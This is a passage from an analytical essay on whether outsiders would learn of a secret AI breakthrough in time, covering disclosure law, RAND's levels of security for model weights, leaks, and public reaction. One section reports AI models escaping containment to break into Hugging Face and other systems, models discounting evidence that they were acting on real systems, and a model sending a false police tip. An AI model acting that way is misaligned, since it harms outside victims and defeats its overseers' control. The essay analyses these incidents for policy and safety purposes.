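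SB 53 has exceptions that such a partnership could use. The act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. A lab could agree to secrecy terms in a federal contract and then argue that those terms barred the lab from sending California its summaries. It's unclear whether a court would accept this argument, but a state official who received nothing might not know there was anything to challenge.

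However, a lab would have to trust the government first, and in 2026 that trust was often missing. The US government tried to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab might reasonably fear that the president would take over the project, favour a competitor or announce the breakthrough himself to claim credit. Anthropic still briefed senior officials about Mythos Preview during its legal fight with the government, which supports Kokotajlo's view that labs will talk to the government even when relations are bad. It then told the public too, so the briefing didn't lead to lasting secrecy.

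Telling officials also adds people who could leak. By the formula for employees, 30 people who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking per month have a 9% chance of producing a leak within three months. Adding 70 officials who are just as likely to leak raises the chance to 26%. If the threat of prison makes the officials only a tenth as likely to leak, the chance rises to 11% instead. Classification might also deter the lab's own staff, in which case government involvement could make a leak less likely overall.

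Kokotajlo's argument is fairly convincing about who would hear first, but less convincing that everyone who heard would stay quiet for long, particularly if rival labs were close behind and had their own contacts in the White House. Either way, a government knowing about a breakthrough is weak evidence that the public soon will.

### Proposals that would change the answer

The least burdensome proposal is for labs to publish their best internal test results, as Kokotajlo has suggested. Results show what a system can do without showing how to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published scores for unreleased models in late 2026, so this is practical. Rivals would learn how far behind they were, but Kokotajlo no longer thinks that would make them race much harder.

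A score published on a fixed schedule could still arrive late. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Peter Wildeford wants labs to disclose a capability close to the time they notice it, so that the public has more time to prepare. A lab would have to decide what counts as a new capability, and it might avoid running a test that would force it to announce one. Rules requiring certain tests at set points in training would help.

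Promises do not guarantee even this much. The leading labs had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models, but Transformer describes two lapses in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both models were public, and it would have been even harder for outsiders to notice a missing report on a secret model.

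California may turn some of these ideas into law. In November 2026, a state report recommended independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report also proposed wider incident reporting, transparency about automated AI research, and powers to shut down dangerous models and restrict the use of AI in designing its successors. Newsom had already signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

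With testing during training, someone outside the lab would learn of a breakthrough much earlier than under SB 53. This testing is only a recommendation, though, and the Legislature would have to write it into law. If the test results stayed as confidential as the quarterly summaries, the state would get an earlier warning but the public would not.

Kokotajlo proposes giving ten thousand outside researchers access to labs' internal models, which he thinks would help put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into looking for hidden dangers. That many people would be very unlikely to keep a startling new ability quiet, and they could check the lab's claims themselves. But some of them might copy the model through distillation, as Chinese labs have reportedly tried to do with Astra. Monitoring would make that harder, but probably wouldn't stop a patient group that spread its questions over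 many accounts.

The most radical proposal comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Its central mechanism is "total research transparency", which the METR researcher discusses in Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run the same experiments as a lab's researchers. Weights and customers' data would stay protected.

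Companies would then find it very hard to make breakthroughs in secret. Outsiders wouldn't need to guess which questions to ask, and scientists at rival companies, who may understand the evidence best, could object as soon as they saw something dangerous. They could also look for secret loyalties that a company had trained into a model that governments might depend on. Evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate over what they could publish.

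The researcher acknowledges that Plan A's transparency would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Protecting the weights would keep thieves from running a finished model, but a country with enough chips could use the published methods to train its own. Plan A is meant to deal with this by having the United States and China limit the race, so its transparency would be much riskier without an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

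The researcher expects governments to settle for a less open system built on outside auditors, and is particularly hopeful about assessors inside the labs. The public would still depend on a few people to notice a breakthrough. Those people would need access that the lab couldn't withdraw when it found something big, and the right to publish their conclusion before a newer model made it obsolete.

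## Would stolen weights or an escaped model reveal the breakthrough?

Officials and assessors see a lab's hidden models only on terms that the lab or the law has set. Theft or escape could expose a breakthrough outside those terms, but to different people. If a state quietly steals the weights, a rival government learns about the model but the public doesn't. If someone posts the weights on the open internet, anyone with enough computers can test them. If a model gets out of its test environment, it may reach outsiders before the lab knows what it has done. The people who run the systems it acts on may notice the damage without knowing what caused it.

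### What could a thief take?

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, mostly from labs, government and the security industry, about how attackers might steal weights. It listed 38 methods, from bribery to armed break-ins, and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it would probably stop. The last column below is a guess at what those attackers would do with a secret model, and isn't part of RAND's analysis.

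| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop | What they might do with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Boast about them or post them online |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sell them or demand a ransom |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Sell them, use them or, in an employee's case, publish them |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Use them in secret |
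| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use them in secret |

If the guess is right, a lab at level 3 would stop most thieves who might publish a stolen model, but not the governments that would keep quiet about it.

Even the lab might not find out about a theft. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that detects a theft may also keep it secret, because an announcement could show the thief how the government detected it.

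The size of the weights makes them somewhat easier to defend. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and RAND suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold it. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second, but 185 days at one megabit a second, by which time the lab might well have replaced the model. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without hindering legitimate use.

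A thief might not need the weights if the breakthrough is a better training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can give one away by chatting at a conference. The study reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods needs eight times the leader's computing power to match its performance, and could remove that disadvantage by stealing the leader's methods.

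The public might eventually notice a theft if the thief's country released a surprisingly good model. But there would be more obvious explanations, such as distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were systematically using distillation to copy American models. Distillation requires access to the original model's answers, so it couldn't easily explain a copy of a model that nobody outside the lab could use, but outsiders who had never seen the original wouldn't recognise the copy.

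### Security in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or below level 3 in late 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Mehta in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic had admitted in its August risk report that its defences weren't good enough against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

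RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 security was not yet possible and that the necessary defences might take around five years to develop. A lab that builds a transformative model before about 2029 may therefore have to rely on defences that a determined state could beat.

Much weaker attackers have already had some success. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) says the break-in happened in July and gave the firm control of two employee accounts. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a case in April, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group didn't need to steal the weights to use the model.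 If it had got in a few weeks earlier, outsiders would have been using a model that Anthropic hadn't yet announced.

Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets, and that racing to build an automated researcher would hand it to China. Hacktron's success doesn't prove this, because taking over two accounts falls far short of copying terabytes of weights. But states have far more money, time and people than a small firm, and RAND's analysis also supports Harjas's conclusion.

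Stronger security would also reduce the public's chances of an accidental warning. Some of RAND's experts wanted labs to give no more than a few dozen people access to the weights. Level 5 would keep weights on a completely isolated network, except when the lab was serving customers. Those measures would make it harder for a spy to steal a secret model, but also for an employee, a contractor or a configuration mistake to reveal it.

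### Weights on the open internet

A public leak would be the clearest warning, because outsiders could test the model themselves. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu. People who tried it noticed that it resembled the work of Mistral, a French AI company, and argued about its origin. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model.

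There have been other leaks. In October 2022 a hacker stole NovelAI's image model days after it went on sale, and the files soon spread online. In July 2024 the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 appeared on 4chan a day before its planned release.

None of these leaks exposed a breakthrough that a lab was trying to hide. Meta had announced LLaMA, NovelAI was already selling its model, and Meta was about to give Llama 3.1 away. Both of RAND's cases also involved weights that a company had given to outsiders. A lab that never shares its weights avoids that risk, although it could still lose them to a hacker or an employee.

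If the weights of a secret model leaked, few people could run them, because loading a 2-terabyte model takes at least 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Universities and companies could do so and publish test results within days. They would find it harder to prove whose model it was unless the lab confirmed it, as Miqu's users discovered.

A hacker can also learn a lab's secrets without publishing anything. In early 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. Executives told staff that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when the New York Times reported the breach. If those discussions had revealed a secret breakthrough, the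 hacker could have known about it for more than a year before the public learned of the breach.

### Who knew about the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a secret that reached a foreign rival before the public. Its leaders hid its cost in the War Department's budget, so most of Congress funded it without knowing. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's plants, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Officials briefed a few leaders of the House in February 1944 and of the Senate that June. Truman didn't get a full briefing until 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

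Newspapers printed very little. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and almost all of them agreed. One exception was the Cleveland Press, which in March 1944 described a secret city in New Mexico run by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and repeated rumours about the weapons it was making.

Soviet intelligence knew far more. In autumn 1941, a spy in London passed on a secret British study that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, later joined the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin in July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little surprise. The public learned about the bomb on 6 August, when the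 United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb without having access to any classified information. He had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and in early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no replies, and papers on fission had almost disappeared from the journals, along with the names of the leading researchers. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered, because spies had already sent similar news.

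Flyorov had detected an effort to build a bomb, but nobody had yet built a working reactor, and the first bomb test was more than three years away.

A lab would find it harder to keep a secret than the Manhattan Project did. It can't ask every newspaper to keep quiet or threaten a talkative employee with wartime espionage laws, and it has customers to satisfy and rivals who try to hire its staff. But stolen weights would be more useful to a rival than stolen bomb plans were. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and didn't test a bomb until August 1949, while a state with enough chips might be running a stolen model within days. A lab can also use a model for months without revealing it, which the United States couldn't do with its bomb.

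In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo uses the comparison to support his prediction that China would find out about a secret AGI project. One wartime case is weak evidence, especially because some of the Soviet Union's best sources were volunteers who believed in its cause. The labs' security in 2026 is better evidence for his view.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

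OpenAI didn't know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI linked suspicious activity on its network to its tests. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

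OpenAI (2026) admitted publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. That was 12 days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but only one day after OpenAI linked its models to the attack. No law required the company to tell the public. If it had stayed silent, people would have known about an unusually capable AI attacker but not who had built it.

The first account left a lot out, and other AI executives wanted to know more about how the break-in had happened (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what it added. Around the end of May, an internal team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided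 the test didn't need to stop. The public learned about that alert 60 days later.

The intrusion exposed a secret model. OpenAI said on 21 July that the attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated and encrypted. According to the technical report, this prototype was the main driver of the attack. Without the break-in, people outside OpenAI might never have heard of the model. The episode was therefore a specific warning, but it came without test scores or any account of what else the model could do.

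OpenAI could shut the prototype down because it still controlled the weights. A model that had copied itself to rented computers would be much harder to stop. The cloud company might become suspicious of a customer it couldn't identify, or it might notice nothing unusual if the customer paid on time.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. By 9 September it had reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. British government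 testers reported a separate case, and Meta also disclosed an intrusion that summer. The timing suggests that one lab's admission makes it easier, or more urgent, for others to come forward.

A less dramatic case took much longer to come out. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so its recipients had no reason to suspect an AI lab. According to Fortune, the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October, 10 to 14 weeks after the tip, Anthropic told the public about a group of unintended actions by its models on real websites.

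OpenAI had another scare in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, at least a month after work had resumed. OpenAI had caught the problem itself, and there was no outside victim like Hugging Face to announce it first.

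### A new capability, or a failure of containment?

Commentators drew different lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* presented it as a sign of more powerful AI to come. In *Out of Bounds*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) saw it as evidence of deep flaws in the labs' security and in the rules for overseeing them. Both views can be true, but an escape would be an early warning of a breakthrough only if the first is.

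The Hugging Face case is fairly good evidence of capability. The models had to get past OpenAI's controls before they could attack another company, and the most capable one did most of the work. But OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and had left its usual safeguards off, to see how much they could do. British government tests had already shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complicated cyberattacks, and the incident confirmed that such abilities worked against real defences. OpenAI also found that its training might have rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways it hadn't intended, so the attack partly reflected what the models had learned to try.

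The other cases show less. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) groups OpenAI and Anthropic under the headline "Internal Models Escape", but Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake. The models' break-ins showed some hacking skill, but not an ability to escape a closed environment. Haiku 4.5 was a small model that the public could already use, and its filling in a police form did not show a breakthrough.

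The number of incidents can be misleading too. Suppose each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an escape. A lab that runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of at least one escape, and a lab that runs 10,000 has a 63% chance, even if their models are equally capable. A run of escapes could therefore mean that models are improving, that labs are testing them more, or that the controls are poor.

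Outsiders are also more likely to notice clumsy models. Fortune reports that the Hugging Face attackers took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A better attacker might need far fewer attempts and leave less evidence. And a model could be transformative because it is good at AI research, yet never access a computer outside its lab.

OpenAI now runs its frontier training with no live internet access and keeps testing whether its strongest models can escape. If these controls work, fewer companies will be harmed the way Hugging Face was. But the public would also lose the warning that comes from accidents like the one that revealed OpenAI's research prototype. A lab could keep improving a well-contained model without giving any outsider a reason to ask about it.

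## Would the public recognise a warning and believe it in time?

A warning sign from inside a lab helps the public only if people believe it while they can still act. Even after the Hugging Face break-in became public, commentators disagreed about what it showed. Some researchers have long expected such disputes to continue until advanced AI arrives.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had behaved the same way, nobody would have reacted in about 2% of groups (0.25³), but five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that nobody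 wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking on the others, and sees only calm people.

A fire alarm breaks this deadlock by creating common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky predicted that no warning of AGI would be widely believed, because people could explain away any sign short of a working AGI. When a program beat the best human players at Go, some observers concluded that AI was becoming more general, while others concluded that Go needed less intelligence than they had thought.

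He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Anyone who knows less than the people on the leading project will probably be even more surprised.

One reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so a forecaster who keeps saying "20" is reasoning correctly but gives no warning. The comparison fits a breakthrough that depends on a single unpredictable idea, but it fits AI in 2026 less well because outsiders can measure time horizons and watch them grow.

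Yudkowsky expected the heads of AI research groups to go on mocking fears of catastrophe until the end, and so far he has been wrong. Mills reported that by November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman had called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. But Yudkowsky also expected people to keep disagreeing about how close AGI was even after the subject became respectable, and they do.

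### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that people rarely get an alarm of this kind, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though a real fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left readily when someone in a vest told them to go.

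Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but thinks it delays them rather than stopping them from acting. In her account, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else goes to look, and concern builds. She gives several examples of people acting on a danger without a single decisive alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences supported them and countries began banning the chemicals responsible. Biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms, although some colleagues opposed the effort throughout.

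Amodei's change of position fits Grace's account. He once wrote that much stronger action on AI would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By late 2026 he was proposing a waiting period for new models. No single event obviously changed his mind, though the summer's break-ins may have contributed.

However, Grace's examples mostly involve evidence that many scientists could examine and debate for years. Evidence about a secret model builds up inside the lab, where only the staff can discuss it. Her reply is therefore stronger for general warnings than for specific ones, which may reach the public all at once, from a source that people have good reason to doubt.

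### Why might people dismiss a true leak?

In January 2025, anonymous posters on X claimed to be OpenAI insiders and said the company had achieved superintelligence, or would within weeks. None of them proved that they worked there. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Gwern's comments about o1 had fuelled the rumours, which Gwern himself didn't believe.

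Conflicting statements from OpenAI's own staff added to the confusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer wrote that he missed the days "when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". His colleague Noam Brown complained of "vague AI hype" and said the company had not achieved superintelligence. Altman then told people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100, though he had written earlier that month that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

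The rumours were wrong about superintelligence, but OpenAI's reasoning models were improving quickly. Readers who ignored the episode lost little, which may make them more likely to ignore future rumours.

Suppose one in 50 viral claims of a secret breakthrough is true. Someone who dismisses them all will be right 98% of the time but will miss the real breakthrough. A claim is more likely true than false only if the evidence for it is more than 49 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. An anonymous post falls far short of that, because anybody can write one.

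Companies also gain from making their models sound extraordinary. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote "I feel that we were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He thought the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors and that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what it did. Two months later, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warnings, and that the company was now selling a model it had called too dangerous to release.

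Marcus is right that Anthropic had a financial interest in the story. But the version it released to the public passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so the release didn't show that the original worry was fake. Marcus also accepted that the demonstration was a good reason to improve regulation and security. He mostly disagreed about how urgent the threat was, which is hard for outsiders to settle when the company controls access to the model.

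People may not believe a lab's denials either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If a lab denied a leak, many people would suspect it of hiding something, whether the leak was true or false.

### What would convince a sceptic?

When employees told Axios about their fears in November, readers had to rely on the sources' judgement and the reporter's checks. Internal papers or logs would have been better evidence, though AI now makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. Such documents would be more credible if two people who didn't know each other supplied matching copies, or if the documents contained technical details that specialists could test.

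A demonstration would be harder to fake. A reporter could ask outside experts for an unsolved problem whose answer they could check, and an employee could give it to the hidden model. A hoaxer would have to solve the problem some other way. But the employee would be taking a serious risk, because the lab could probably tell from its logs who had asked the question.

Results are most convincing when people can check them without trusting anyone involved. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the day after its release. By contrast, mathematicians took about three years to confirm Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. A checked proof also helps with the embarrassment that worries Grace, who thinks people find it easier to voice concern when they can point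 to something other than their own judgement.

A leaker would still need documents to connect a mathematical proof to a particular model, and no such proof can show whether the model is under control. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". To test that claim, outsiders would need records of how the model behaved, or the word of an assessor who had seen those records and had no stake in the company.

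### Have past warnings changed anything?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of its online supplement, they write that people used to expect the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models had since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug".

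They think the early signs were easy to dismiss because they came from weak models in artificial settings. The damage people see may never be in proportion to the danger, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the supplement, adds that the first person to raise an alarm is usually the most easily alarmed, and raises it too early. Others correctly dismiss that alarm, then struggle to take the subject seriously when the technology improves. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient.

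A disaster wouldn't necessarily help. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, labs could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Covid didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though experts couldn't rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. They also cite the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which Iraq had not carried out. Some American officials already wanted to topple its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. On this view, a shock mostly helps people who already know what they want to do.

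Americans are now clearly worried about AI, so "shrug" poorly describes the reaction since the supplement's August 2025 account. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Max Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

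The break-ins of summer 2026 may not have caused much of this worry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The question was about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of escaped models without changing their answer. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

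Concern has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that politics made dangerous virus research harder to regulate after Covid, and the same could happen with AI.

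### From concern to action

People can tell a pollster they are worried without changing anything they do. They also disagree about what should happen. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

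Governments and labs acted on some warnings in 2026, whereas the most pessimistic reading of the supplement would suggest that they ignore them all. The White House got leading companies to sign its accord, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining for a recent model.

The lawsuit and OpenAI's pause followed specific incidents that the people in charge already knew about, whereas the accord covers AI development in general, so a government could agree to it without knowing what any particular lab had built. Broad public concern makes such agreements easier, but it helps less when someone leaks a claim about one secret model, because an official must then decide within weeks whether to believe the claim and whom to send.

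OpenAI paused quickly because it could see its own logs and needed nobody's permission. If the warning had come from outside the company, someone would first have had to persuade OpenAI or a court to act.

### How fast can a government respond?

The White House accord was quick by government standards, since it was voluntary and Congress didn't have to pass anything. It was signed on 29 September, and its minimum standards are due about four months later, on 31 January 2027. At November's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would double slightly more than once in that time.

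The table compares this delay with others. The last column shows what each delay would mean if progress sped up until time horizons doubled every month.

| From | To | Delay | Growth in time horizons at the November 2026 rate | Growth if they doubled monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing of the accord | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | 93 days | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| Signing of the accord | Deadline for minimum standards | 124 days | 2.2 times | 17 times |
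| OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face | Deadline for minimum standards | 194 days | 3.4 times | 83 times |
| Introduction of the federal whistleblower bill | August 2026, still not law | 15 months | 18 times | About 33,000 times |

The third row may be unfair to the White House, because it isn't clear how far the break-in prompted the accord. The deadlines could also slip, and standards take time to affect what labs do. But a government can respond to an emergency much faster than it writes standards, especially if it already has the legal power it needs.

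At the November rate, labs' models would become about twice as capable, by this measure, during a four-month response. Rules could still work if officials wrote them with stronger models in mind. With monthly doublings, models would have changed so much by the time the standards took effect that the original warning might hardly apply to them.

### If an intelligence explosion lasts only months

The time left to use a warning is the length of the explosion minus the time it takes for the news to get out, for people to believe it and for somebody to respond. Suppose the explosion lasts six months. The news takes six weeks, as it did with Mythos Preview, officials need two weeks to satisfy themselves that it is true, and the response takes as long as the accord's standards:

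6 − 1.4 − 0.5 − 4.1 = 0 months

The response would take effect just as the explosion ended. If the explosion lasted two years, the same delays would leave 18 months.

Preparation could shorten the response. Grace points out that fire alarms work partly because somebody wrote the rules in advance, when caution didn't look like panic. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood. A government could decide now which finding by an outside assessor would trigger an inspection or a pause, and who would give the order. If that cut the response to two weeks, a six-month explosion would leave about three and a half months.

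A trigger is useful only if it comes with an action that people will take. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the "Critical" level, because the company's policy called for safeguards at that level, not a halt. A government that wanted development to stop at a threshold would have to say so before a lab crossed it.

People who expect gradual progress think this calculation assumes too much. They argue that AI has improved through years of work and investment, and that future systems will still be very good at some tasks and bad at others. They therefore expect weaker models to fail in public before a stronger one can do irreversible harm. The Hugging Face attack was arguably such a failure, because it was alarming and public but did limited damage. If progress continues like this, people will have several chances to learn from their mistakes, and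 a response that takes four months will often be fast enough.

One objection is that gradual progress in each ability can still produce a sudden change in what a system can do overall. Suppose an AI needs three abilities to run a research programme by itself, and it reaches human level in them one at a time. By the time it reaches that level in the third, it may be far better than people at the first two. Outsiders who had watched it fail for years because it lacked the third ability could then see it go from needing constant help to outperforming a human team within one generation of models.
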